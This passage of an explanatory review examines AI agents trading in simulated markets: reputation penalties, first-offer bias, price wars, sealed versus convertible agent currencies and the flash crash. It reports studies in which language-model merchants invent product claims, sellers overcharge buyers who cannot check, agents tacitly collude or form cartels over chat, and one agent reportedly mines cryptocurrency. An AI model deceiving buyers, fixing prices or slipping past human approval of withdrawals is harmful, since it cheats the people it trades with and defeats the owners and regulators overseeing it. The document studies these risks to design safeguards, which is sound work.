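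Unlike in TruthMarketTwin, buyers ended up worse off in the market with warrants. They paid 20% more for warranted goods out of the same budget, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some also challenged true claims and lost the challenge fee. The working paper reports fewer false claims with warrants but does not yet include a statistical test of the difference. Much of the harm to buyers comes from the fixed $2 surcharge, which competition might reduce in a real market.

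The judge in this experiment ruled correctly on every challenge. A judge that made mistakes would give buyers a way to cheat, by challenging honest sellers. With TruthMarketTwin's figures, a buyer pays $1 for a chance at $8, so these challenges would be profitable if the judge wrongly sided with the buyer more than one time in eight.

### A penalty based on complaints

Many claims are too expensive to judge. A platform can't easily test whether a jacket is organic cotton or whether a data company checked its figures twice. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only the complaints a platform sees, some of which are mistaken.

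One study built a market from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant was a language model that saw rivals' listings and some of a product's true attributes, then wrote its own listing. A claim counted as a fabrication if the product's full record did not support it. Even when instructed to list only genuine attributes, merchants facing competition had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, depending on the model. The paper's abstract presents these figures as a share of listings, but the paper defines the fabrication rate as the share of added claims that are false.

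The prompts in these tests included pressure that contradicted the instruction to be honest. One version told the merchant that its only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness. Another told it to omit nothing that rivals advertised and to ignore generic disclaimers. The figures therefore partly measure which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Rewording the honesty instruction in five other ways helped little. The exception was a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty. Under the first kind of pressure, this warning lowered fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, stayed above 70%.

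Lying also attracted buyers. When language models acted as shoppers and chose between an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, Gemma chose the false listing 80% of the time, and the other three models chose it even more often.

The simplest response is a flat penalty that lowers a merchant's reputation in proportion to its complaints. As in the earlier example of false accusations, this punishes honest merchants for their customers' mistakes. Yang and colleagues instead subtract

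*c*(1 + λ*r*) · max(0, *D* − τ)

from the merchant's reputation after each round, where:

- *D* is the merchant's complaint rate.
- τ is a tolerance, set at 0.075 in their market. Only complaints above it count, and the "max" makes the penalty zero for anyone below it.
- *r* is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1.
- λ, about 3.6 here, sets how much more heavily the penalty falls on merchants with a high reputation.
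- *c* sets the overall severity.

For example, suppose *c* = 0.5 and a merchant has a reputation of 0.8, but 17.5% of its customers complain. The complaint rate exceeds the tolerance by 0.10, and the multiplier is 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 3.88. The penalty is 0.5 × 3.88 × 0.10, or about 0.19, so the merchant's reputation drops to about 0.61 before any recovery.

| Merchant | Complaint rate | Flat penalty, 0.5*D* | Yang and colleagues' penalty |
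|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, reputation 1.0 | 5% | 0.025 | 0 |
| Dishonest, reputation 0.2 | 17.5% | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Dishonest, reputation 0.8 | 17.5% | 0.088 | 0.194 |

The platform sets the tolerance from its own data. Honest merchants should cluster at the lowest complaint rates, so the platform takes a low point in the distribution and adds a margin. This works only if enough merchants are nearly honest. If most merchants lie, the platform may mistake a liar's complaint rate for an honest merchant's and set the tolerance too high.

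The value of λ depends on Yang and colleagues' untested assumption that customers check trusted merchants less carefully. The value of 3.6 implies that a cheated customer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about the worst-rated merchant as about the best-rated one. If customers hold highly rated merchants to a higher standard, the multiplier would punish those merchants too harshly.

In the simulation, honest merchants kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under three established reputation formulas and 91% under a strong flat penalty. Without the tolerance, the new penalty did worse than any of these, at 89%. With the tolerance, it also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest merchants on all four models. Part of its benefit came from low ratings steering buyers away from liars, which works even if the liars never change.

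### Why the merchants needed a reminder

With the penalty alone, merchants kept inventing attributes at about the same rate, even though they could see their reputation and sales fall. Unlike a rational seller, the models mostly did not connect these losses to their lies.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a reflection step. Whenever a merchant's reputation fell, they put a short note in its next prompt telling it to reverse whatever it had changed in its last listing because the change was hurting it. The note did not mention honesty or identify the false claim. In a second version, the merchant kept a reminder for the rest of the run.

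To check whether the note's content mattered, the researchers gave other merchants a neutral note of similar length at the same moments, asking them to review their wording and workflow. The neutral note had almost no effect, with or without the penalty. Compared with the neutral note and no penalty, the lasting reminder and the penalty together cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points on the two open models. The reductions were smaller on GPT-4.1-mini (17 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (34 points), which had lied less to begin with.

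Explaining the rule beforehand was much less effective. Some merchants read in every prompt that false claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. They often repeated this reasoning, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6% to 31% for merchants that received the note after a loss. This differs from the result in TruthMarketTwin, where a description of the warrant seems to have been enough, possibly because TruthMarketTwin's sellers read exact dollar figures for each choice, while these merchants read a general warning alongside a statement that the most attractive listing wins.

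Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty rather than obedience. Their main evidence is that merchants whose reputation never fell, and so never saw the note, lied freely. But the note orders the merchant to undo its last change, and the lasting version also forbids bringing the change back, so a merchant could comply without caring about its sales. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need a note that reports the loss and lets the merchant decide how to respond.

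The step also depends on the seller's owner, who controls the prompt. A platform could send the note to owners as a notification, and an owner who was losing sales might welcome it. Another owner might tell the agent to lie just enough to stay within the tolerance. Yang and colleagues tried this, and the models misjudged the tolerance so badly that their reputations collapsed. An agent that judged it correctly would stay within it and do little harm, as long as cheated customers usually complained.

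### When nobody can see the cheating

Both remedies fail if the buyer never learns of the lie. Suppose only one false claim in ten leads to a successful challenge. A seller with an $8 warrant then loses an average of 80 cents per false claim, and in TruthMarketTwin still earns $5.20 on a fake, compared with $4 for honest work. The warrant would have to exceed $20, on goods that sell for $8, for honesty to pay better.

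The complaint-based penalty has a sharper limit, since it is zero when complaints fall below the tolerance. If fewer than 7.5% of cheated customers complain, a merchant can invent everything without penalty. The multiplier for trusted merchants doesn't help, because it multiplies zero. Suppose 30% of the customers cheated by the worst-rated merchant complain. Under Yang and colleagues' assumption about trust, only about 6.5% of those cheated by the best-rated merchant would complain, so that merchant could lie without penalty.

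Cheating of this sort is common in expert services. If the importer's agent pays another agent to clear a shipment through customs, it can see whether the shipment cleared, but not whether the expensive filing was necessary or even made. Economists call such services credence goods. In Erlei and Meub's simulated market for them, each buyer was equally likely to have a large or a small problem. An expensive treatment solved either one, while a cheap treatment solved only the small one.

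A liability rule, which required sellers to solve the buyer's problem, ended ineffective treatment. In one-round markets, every buyer took part under this rule, but almost none did without it unless sellers were told to maximise the two sides' total gain. Sellers who were given no objective, or were told to maximise their own profit, still overcharged whenever they could, because the rule required only that the problem be solved. Another rule let buyers see which treatment they received, so sellers had to charge for what they delivered. In the 16-round markets, sellers still gave the cheap treatment to buyers with large problems under this rule. When buyers in these markets could not recognise sellers, and sellers had no stated objective, the rule cut the share of possible gains that the two sides achieved from 47% to 9%. In an earlier experiment with people, it had raised the share from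 13% to 34%.

Like reputation, these rules mattered far less than the sellers' instructions. The figures below are for repeated markets where neither rule applied and buyers could not recognise sellers.

| Sellers | Large problems given the cheap treatment | Overcharging | Seller's profit per round | Buyer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% | $2.36 | $1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 99.8% | 61.5% | $2.04 | $1.61 |
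| GPT-5.1, own profit | 100% | 99.4% | $1.31 | $2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 1.7% | 3.8% | −$0.01 | $5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, both sides' total gain | 6.4% | 7.1% | −$0.82 | $6.23 |

Erlei and Meub's GPT-5.1 sellers, when told to care about fairness, were honest even about what buyers could not check. Yang and colleagues' merchants ignored requests for honesty, but Yang and colleagues added those requests to a prompt that still gave winning sales as the goal, while Erlei and Meub replaced the goal itself. The two studies also used different models, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the wording mattered.

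Agents that are honest because of a penalty seem to become less honest as the penalty fades. Without the lasting reminder, Yang and colleagues' merchants began lying again once their reputations recovered. With it, they stayed mostly honest for the rest of a six-round run, but the penalty was still in force, and nobody tested what happened after it ended. An instruction to be fair doesn't need a penalty, but the owner has to be willing to keep it. In Erlei and Meub's market, sellers with that instruction fell just short of breaking even, and those told to maximise the total gain lost 82 cents a round because they charged too little. An owner could keep the seller honest and raise the price, but buyers that choose mainly on price might go to a cheaper, dishonest seller.

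## Racing to respond first and to undercut

A buyer that chooses on price alone gives sellers a reason to skimp on everything else. Buyers that take whichever offer arrives first can have the same effect, because a seller then gains more from replying sooner than from doing better work. Its rivals have to reply sooner too or lose their customers.

### Buying agents rarely wait for a second offer

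*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study how buying agents choose. Language models act for both customers and businesses. A typical customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a catalogue, messages restaurants, receives proposals with items and prices, and pays for one. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and some tests used building contractors instead of restaurants. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and on a few smaller open models.

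Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business. The share choosing the second or third was often only 0% to 7%. The paper puts the first proposal's advantage at 10 to 30 times, but its own figures show a ratio of only 4.5 when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

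Bansal and colleagues conclude that the bias toward the first proposal rewards speed over quality, but their test does not establish this. They do not say that the proposals varied in quality, and a companion test, on whether agents favour businesses at the top of the search results, used three identical businesses. If the proposals were equally good, customers lost nothing by accepting the first. The test does show that agents rarely wait for alternatives. They would presumably miss better offers that arrived later, but the test did not measure how often.

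Another experiment in the same market suggests that haste might hurt customers. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A purchase that lacked even one required item or amenity was worth nothing to the customer, who therefore lost the whole price. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them. But most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of the list's length, so they may instead have picked the wrong ones to contact.

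Order had little effect on the stronger models when they could see all the options together. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of the three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the search results. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models. It gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels and presented each choice in both orders. Five small open models, each with eight billion weights or fewer, chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. None of the other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, chose one position that consistently, although some leaned towards earlier or later listings.

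PriceBench shows every option at once, so it does not test whether GPT-5.4 would wait for a second offer. *PrefBench* (2026), in which models bargained as sellers with buyers whose preferences they could not see, gives some reason to doubt that newer models are patient. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus each finished at least 7,408 of 7,500 negotiations in the first round, although their instructions were not to aim only for immediate acceptance. They closed more than 99% of deals but earned far lower average profits than a simple rule for making concessions. This haste resembles taking the first offer, but these sellers had no competing offers to compare.

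Training may reduce a selling agent's tendency to settle on one buyer before approaching the others. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an agent that faced three buyers with opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent dealt only with the buyer who bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached another buyer who had $40.11 to spend. After training, it quoted the list price of $34.99 to all three before settling on one.

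### Why speed becomes an arms race

Traders on stock exchanges have raced to be fastest for years. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When news changes what a share is worth, offers at the old price stay open for an instant, and the first trader to accept one makes a profit. Cramton, Budish and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the race is a symptom of flawed market design. In their data, competition among traders had not reduced the size or number of these opportunities, but had only raised the speed needed to capture them.

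The same logic applies to sellers whose customers take the first offer. Suppose two companies sell identical port-tariff reports and together make $1,000 a month before paying for speed. Buying agents take the first offer 90% of the time. If both companies reply equally fast, each makes $500. A faster server costs $300 a month, and if only one company has one, it always replies first.

| | B keeps its old server | B buys a faster server |
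|---|---|---|
| A keeps its old server | A makes $500, B makes $500 | A makes $100, B makes $600 |
| A buys a faster server | A makes $600, B makes $100 | A makes $200, B makes $200 |

Whatever the other does, A and B each make $100 more by buying the server. If both buy it, each makes $200 instead of $500, while their customers get the same report a fraction of a second sooner. Neither is then faster than the other, so each would have just as much reason to buy another $300 upgrade. If both bought that as well, each would lose $100 a month.

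How much a seller will pay for speed depends on how strong the buyers' bias is. If buyers take the first offer with probability *s*, pulling ahead of an equally fast rival, or catching up with a faster one, is worth

(*s* − ½) × $1,000

a month. With *s* at 90%, this is $400, so the server pays for itself. With *s* at 60%, it is only $100 and neither company would buy one. The businesses in Magentic Marketplace could not learn from earlier sales or invest in speed, so the race itself is still a prediction.

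### Collecting offers before choosing

As a remedy, Cramton and colleagues propose that stock exchanges use frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them all together at a single price. Suppose one trader is a thousandth of a second faster than the rest. Its speed matters only if news arrives so close to the deadline that no other trader can get an order in, which is about 1% of the time. Otherwise, traders who have seen the same news have to compete by offering a better price.

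A buying agent could do something similar by collecting offers for a fixed time, say five seconds, before choosing. In the example, both companies could reply within five seconds on their old servers, so a faster one would cost $300 a month and win no extra sales. A marketplace could apply the rule to everyone by holding all the offers and releasing them together. Releasing them in random order would also protect buyers running on the small models that favour the first listing. The tests of listing order suggest that stronger models would use the extra offers reasonably well, since they can compare options side by side.

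Waiting before choosing an offer has drawbacks. Five seconds may be worth more to a buyer than any saving on a one-cent report, and sellers have to keep their offers open until the wait ends. One buyer who waits also does little to stop the race, because sellers choose their servers to suit the whole market. Simple x402 purchases mostly avoid the race, since the seller posts a price and the buyer either pays it or doesn't. But an agent that queried ten sellers at once and paid the first to respond would reward speed again.

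Tomašev and colleagues expect speed to matter in bargaining too. They forecast "high-frequency negotiation" between personal assistants, by analogy with high-frequency trading. In one of their scenarios, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on requests that matter more to its user. If assistants could bargain almost instantly, users might want theirs to negotiate more often to get the best deal.

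Tomašev and colleagues point out that some of this effort would be useful, because it could help reconcile people's preferences. But they worry that people with the most capable assistants would gain the most, and that rapid interactions could cause something like the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices, which might then spread to the human economy. Evidence from current models doesn't yet support the forecast of intense bargaining, since the models in PrefBench nearly always settled in one round. A race to reply first needs no bargaining, though, so it could develop with existing models.

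### A price war among five firms

If speed no longer wins sales, sellers have to compete on price or quality. The models their customers use will partly determine which they emphasise. Kireyev found that, given the same hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393. Customers who use models like GPT-5.4 therefore give hotels a much stronger reason to cut prices.

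Karten and colleagues studied price competition in the market where they later trained a price-setting firm. Five firms, all run by the same model, sell one identical product for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit, $2 a day in overheads, and a daily tax of 5% on its cash. Each customer looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm that runs out of cash goes bankrupt and cannot return. Because of the tax, a firm that sold nothing would last about 51 days instead of about 250.

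In the basic version, customers compared three firms and no firm had special instructions to keep prices stable.

| Model running the firms | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the GPT firms did much the same. Customers benefited only briefly, because once most firms had failed, a survivor could charge more than three times its cost. The Sonnet firms settled on a price that kept all five in business, and their customers ended up paying the least. Each percentage covers 15 firms across three runs, so 87% is 13 bankruptcies and 67% is 10.

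Bankruptcies became more common when customers compared more firms, because comparing prices lets customers reward the cheapest firm. A customer who sees all five firms gives the cheapest one the whole sale. When Karten and colleagues told three of the five firms never to sell below cost, between 13% and 20% of firms failed if customers saw one price. If customers saw three prices, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms failed. If customers saw all five, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even when all five firms had the instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of those models, so its perfect record in the basic version depended on customers not comparing every price.

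### What decides between a price war and a cartel

Other experiments have found sellers keeping prices above the competitive price, at which no seller could raise its profit for the current round by changing its own price alone. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers manage it without an agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had already observed it among simpler programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their programs, which used a trial-and-error method called Q-learning, punished price cuts for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

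*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports a similar result from language models that had no training for the task. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 rounds and could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the prompt. When the prompt repeated the importance of profit, the two agents together earned nearly as much as a monopoly would. Prices were lower when the prompt instead included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The main results also held with the much newer GPT-5.2.

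Concern about price wars was part of the reason for the high prices in Fish and colleagues' simulation. They restarted it at various points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by an average of about 5% of the markup a monopoly would charge. The Gemini firms in Karten and colleagues' market stood to lose at least as much from a price war, so something else must explain the difference between the two markets.

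The number of sellers may affect whether agents undercut each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pricing game with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1, changing one condition at a time. They told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period and "impatient" ones to focus on immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
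|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents based on models of different sizes | 21% |

With five sellers, as in Karten and colleagues' market, collusion almost disappeared. But the number of sellers does not fully explain the difference, because four sellers can collude very successfully. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits four sellers captured over 200 rounds. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and four of a small DeepSeek model 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured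 none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. Gemini models sustained high prices in Lee's market but ruined one another in Karten and colleagues' market. They were different versions of Gemini, but the contrast suggests that the market's rules matter as well as the model.

The studies also differed in what customers cared about. Customers in Karten and colleagues' market saw no difference between firms except price. Those in Lee's and in Fish and colleagues' markets had preferences among products, so a small price cut won over only some of them, which makes undercutting less rewarding. Yet Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that two agents could keep prices high even when their goods were identical and the cheaper seller got every sale.

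In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, prices depended largely on what the agents could see. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, kept prices well above cost. When agents saw only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell to nearly the lowest possible level. The researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated goods to find out which difference mattered. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary had the largest effects. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each setting had only five runs and the results varied widely between them.

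A full record may help because it lets an agent see its rival answer one price cut with another. Karten and colleagues' firms saw only three days of their own history and some of their rivals' prices from the previous day, while Fish and colleagues' agents saw 100 rounds of both. Karten and colleagues' firms also had overheads and could go bankrupt. The sellers in Lee's market and in Fish and colleagues' had no overheads, so they could survive a price war and try a higher price later. These differences might explain why one market collapsed and the others did not, but Karten and colleagues did not test this by varying the firms' memory or costs.

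Communication makes a cartel much easier to organise. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which selling agents had an optional chat channel and instructions to maximise their profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. One seller proposed that all of them ask for 63, the highest bid from buyers, and promised that nobody would undercut. Models have also formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between competing businesses.

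Even a successful cartel gives each member a reason to undercut it. In Lee's market, if all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each makes a profit of 0.20 a round. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold, it makes 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08. When Lee mixed the models, Gemini opened at the highest price and kept the market's prices up, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. An owner choosing a model based on profit would prefer one that follows to one that leads, but if every owner did so, there might be no seller left to keep prices up. Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general, though, and markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets.

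An open agent economy has features that favour both outcomes. Prices on x402 are public, so sellers can track their rivals' prices as closely as the agents that kept prices high in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. Buying agents can compare every seller just as easily, and Karten and colleagues' firms failed most often when buyers could do this. Since a wallet is free, new sellers can easily enter and undercut a cartel. But an owner that runs several apparently competing sellers can set all their prices itself.

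## Sealed and permeable agent economies

A price war among selling agents can bankrupt real companies if the agents trade in dollars, but it does little harm to people if the agents' money buys nothing outside their market. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, defines permeability as the extent to which events in an agent economy and the human economy affect each other. It classifies agent economies by permeability and by origin, meaning whether they were deliberately designed or grew up unplanned as companies adopted agents for their own reasons.

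| | Sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| By design | A test market whose money is worthless outside | A supervised pilot in which agents run a campus's energy grid |
| By accident | Agents trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical | Agents simply join the existing human economy |

Permeability is a matter of degree and depends partly on the economy's size. Even an economy with its own money would affect outsiders if a large share of all business passed through it.

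### Why an open economy is the default

Tomašev and colleagues expect the bottom-right corner of the table unless somebody intervenes. Companies are already deploying agents and adopting protocols that let agents from different developers communicate, without first having to agree on a boundary. Most agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses, which want ordinary money. Sealing an agent economy would require new institutions and infrastructure.

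No single company can seal an agent economy, because its permeability depends on every company's choices. Suppose 100 companies run selling agents that accept only credits with no outside value. Any of them can earn an extra $5 a month by accepting dollars too, but each one that does raises every company's expected monthly loss from a spreading crash by 10 cents. Accepting dollars leaves a company $4.90 a month better off whatever the others do, but if all 100 accept them, each gains $5 and expects to lose $10.

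Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents on the open internet, where no authority can set rules for everyone. A company can still restrict what its own agents may do, have them deal only through infrastructure it trusts, and set hard limits on how fast each agent acts and how many resources it uses. These measures limit the company's own losses but don't protect its competitors' agents.

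### One thousand credits in three economies

An economy's permeability affects what an agent's earnings are worth, and so what its owner gains from hoarding, fraud or attacking an exchange. Suppose a data company's agent holds 1,000 credits in each of three economies. In the first, a credit buys a dollar's worth of computing and nothing else. In the second, an exchange also buys credits for $1 each, up to 100 a month per agent, and a person must approve every request. In the third, the credits are stablecoins.

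| | Computing only | Capped exchange | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of 1,000 credits to the owner | Whatever computing the agent can use | $100 a month for ten months, or computing | $1,000 now |
| Reason to hoard | Future computing | Future computing or dollars, paid out slowly | Savings that can buy anything |
| Gain if the credits came from a fraud that takes three months to discover | Computing used before discovery | $300, plus any computing used | $1,000 |
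| Gain from getting round the exchange's controls | None, as there is no exchange | Another $700 for the same fraudster | None, as anyone may already convert |

In the first economy, an agent that needs 300 credits of computing and expects no more work has no use for the other 700. However, computing is useful for many goals, so the general argument for gathering resources still applies. An agent could also turn credits that are worthless outside a sealed economy into money by using the computing to mine cryptocurrency, as ROME tried to do. Designers would therefore have to control what the processors send out as well as who accepts the credits.

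The cap in the second economy helps mainly by giving investigators time to discover fraud. If they need three months, the owner will have cashed out only 300 credits by then, and the exchange can freeze the rest. But an owner who spreads the credits over ten identities can cash out all 1,000 in the first month, so the cap has to apply to owners instead of agents. The exchange also becomes a target, because someone who deceived or bribed the approver could withdraw everything before the investigation ended, and someone who could forge credits would gain far more.

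Payments over x402 already belong to the third economy, since nearly all of their value moves in the stablecoin USDC. The protocol doesn't cap how much sellers can withdraw or require a person to approve withdrawals. Attackers therefore have no exchange controls to evade, and wallets are their obvious targets.

All of these gains go to the owner, but agents may also hoard money when nobody rewards them for it. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated town, modelled on Pokhara in Nepal, where 100 agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. No money could enter or leave. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, they still held 96.7% of it 311 time steps later. Sellers changed the price of only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items.

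Replacing the model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured, while deleting the agents' memories had no detectable effect. The idle money therefore probably reflects the models' habits more than anything the agents learned in the town. A sealed economy could fail simply because its agents don't spend their money.

### A separate currency with a supervised exchange

Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully sealed agent economy would be useless, since its value to people depends on what comes out of it. *SYLVA* (2026), a design for a market in agents' services, lists three kinds of service in which open markets keep an advantage because one large AI model can't easily absorb them: negotiations between organisations that aren't allowed to pool their data, such as a hospital and an insurer; services that depend on live private data or control physical equipment; and regulated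 work, such as tax filing, for which the provider puts up a deposit. A full seal would exclude all three because they involve contact with the outside world.

As a compromise, Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents that could be exchanged for ordinary money. A company could buy agent currency to secure a computing budget, or convert it into a budget for actions in the real world. Regulators would oversee the exchange to keep it from undermining the boundary between the agent and human economies. There could also be several currencies, each for one community or purpose, so that a failure in one need not spread to the rest.

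The model for this is community currencies, local money that towns, charities or companies issue to encourage local activity. Researchers recommend that these currencies circulate quickly, to discourage hoarding, and that exchange into other money be either prohibited or kept under a low limit. The town in Regmi and colleagues' simulation had no such exchange, but its money hardly circulated, so a designer can't assume that preventing exchange will make money circulate quickly.

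Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter boundary in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They worry that many specialised agents might together reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent had it. They want agent markets kept apart from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved interfaces, and people would check code, payments and messages before these took effect outside. They still prefer a controlled boundary to a complete seal, which would make the market less realistic.

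It calls the resulting conflict the leakage problem. Every channel that makes the market useful is also a way for harm to get out, and human approval is a weak safeguard if agents can send more requests than people can check. Suppose 10,000 agents each ask to exchange 100 credits once a month, and each request takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes 333 hours a month, or about two full-time staff. If the agents split their requests into single credits, the exchange needs about 200 staff. A minimum request size would stop the splitting, but not a rapid rise in the number of agents.

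One remedy in *Distributional AGI Safety* is a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. The paper doesn't propose a rate, but at a tenth of a cent per message, a million probing messages would cost $1,000, while twenty messages of bargaining over a $60 survey would cost two cents. But it would also add a fifth to the price of a one-cent report that takes two messages to buy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the tax has drawbacks.

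### How game money leaked

People may find ways to exchange a currency that its designers meant to keep sealed, as players of online games did. In *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a 2011 report for the World Bank, Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist explain that designers expected games such as EverQuest to work like Monopoly, with no real money changing hands. Around 1999, players began to auction their game goods on eBay. The winning bidder paid by cheque or money order, and the seller then handed over the goods inside the game. The game's records would have shown only one player giving something to another.

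Professional suppliers soon took over, and some employed people in low-wage countries to play for currency all day. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimate that this unofficial trade was worth $3.0 billion in 2009, compared with $12.6 billion for the online games industry. About a quarter of players bought something each year.

The $3.0 billion figure is probably too low by the report's own method, which multiplies the number of players by the share who buy and the amount each buyer spends. For Europe, North America and Japan, 30 million players, a 22% share and $369 per buyer give $2.4 billion, but the report lists $578 million. That amount matches a calculation using $87.50 per buyer, the report's spending figure for developing countries. Correcting this would raise the total to about $4.9 billion, although the $369 is itself extrapolated from a Korean survey.

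Convertibility also made theft profitable. Thieves would have had much less reason to take currency they could not sell. The Nosy Gamer (2011) quotes a passage from the World Bank report in which one industry expert estimates that retailers got 30% of their currency from people playing by hand, 50% from automated players and 20% from hackers who stole it from other players' accounts.

In 2005 Sony made the trade official for some of its games by opening a marketplace where players could trade game goods for real money, and it charged a fee. Few other companies copied it, and many later sold game goods to players themselves. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist judge that direct sales left outside suppliers few opportunities, while an official marketplace left them many because it gave them better security and easier access to customers. By analogy, a supervised exchange for agents might make the trade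 visible without reducing the incentive to farm credits.

A private currency can also leak into ordinary shops. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, issued "QQ coins" for use on its messaging service. South China Morning Post's *Virtual coin makes its mark on the real world* reports that the central bank planned to regulate virtual money after people asked whether the coins threatened the yuan. In 2009, two Chinese ministries ruled that virtual currency could buy only virtual goods and services from its issuer, according to Finextra's *China bans use of virtual cash for trade in the wider economy*. By then, Tencent's service had at least 220 million users. A government can impose a seal that no single company could, but in this case it acted only after the currency had spread.

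Agents' owners could copy the players' method. One owner's agent pays 1,000 credits for a worthless report, and the owner of the agent that sold it sends the first owner $600 by bank transfer. The ledger records an ordinary sale. This would double the reward for the fraudster in the second economy above, who could get only $300 through the official exchange before being discovered. A tighter cap would slow the official exchange further and make these unofficial trades more attractive.

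*SYLVA* treats a related problem, the hidden resale of services outside its official records, as unsolved. It proposes that major suppliers give wholesale discounts only on purchases with a verified record of origin. A reseller who hid a sale would lose the discount, which would deter hidden sales worth less than the discount but not larger ones.

### How a crash crosses a boundary

A crash can spread beyond an agent economy all at once, rather than one transaction at a time as fraud does. Tomašev and colleagues cite the crash of 6 May 2010 as a warning. US share prices collapsed and recovered that day within about half an hour. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, an investment company started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was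 set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

That rule made the program sell faster when others traded more. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began trading them with one another. In about 15 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Heavy trading therefore made the market seem able to absorb more contracts than it could. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders acting as go-betweens never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell.

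The crash reached ordinary shares through arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the same or a similar thing where it is expensive. As the futures fell, arbitrageurs bought them and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down. The same trades normally keep prices in the two markets consistent. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the regulators, reports that over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

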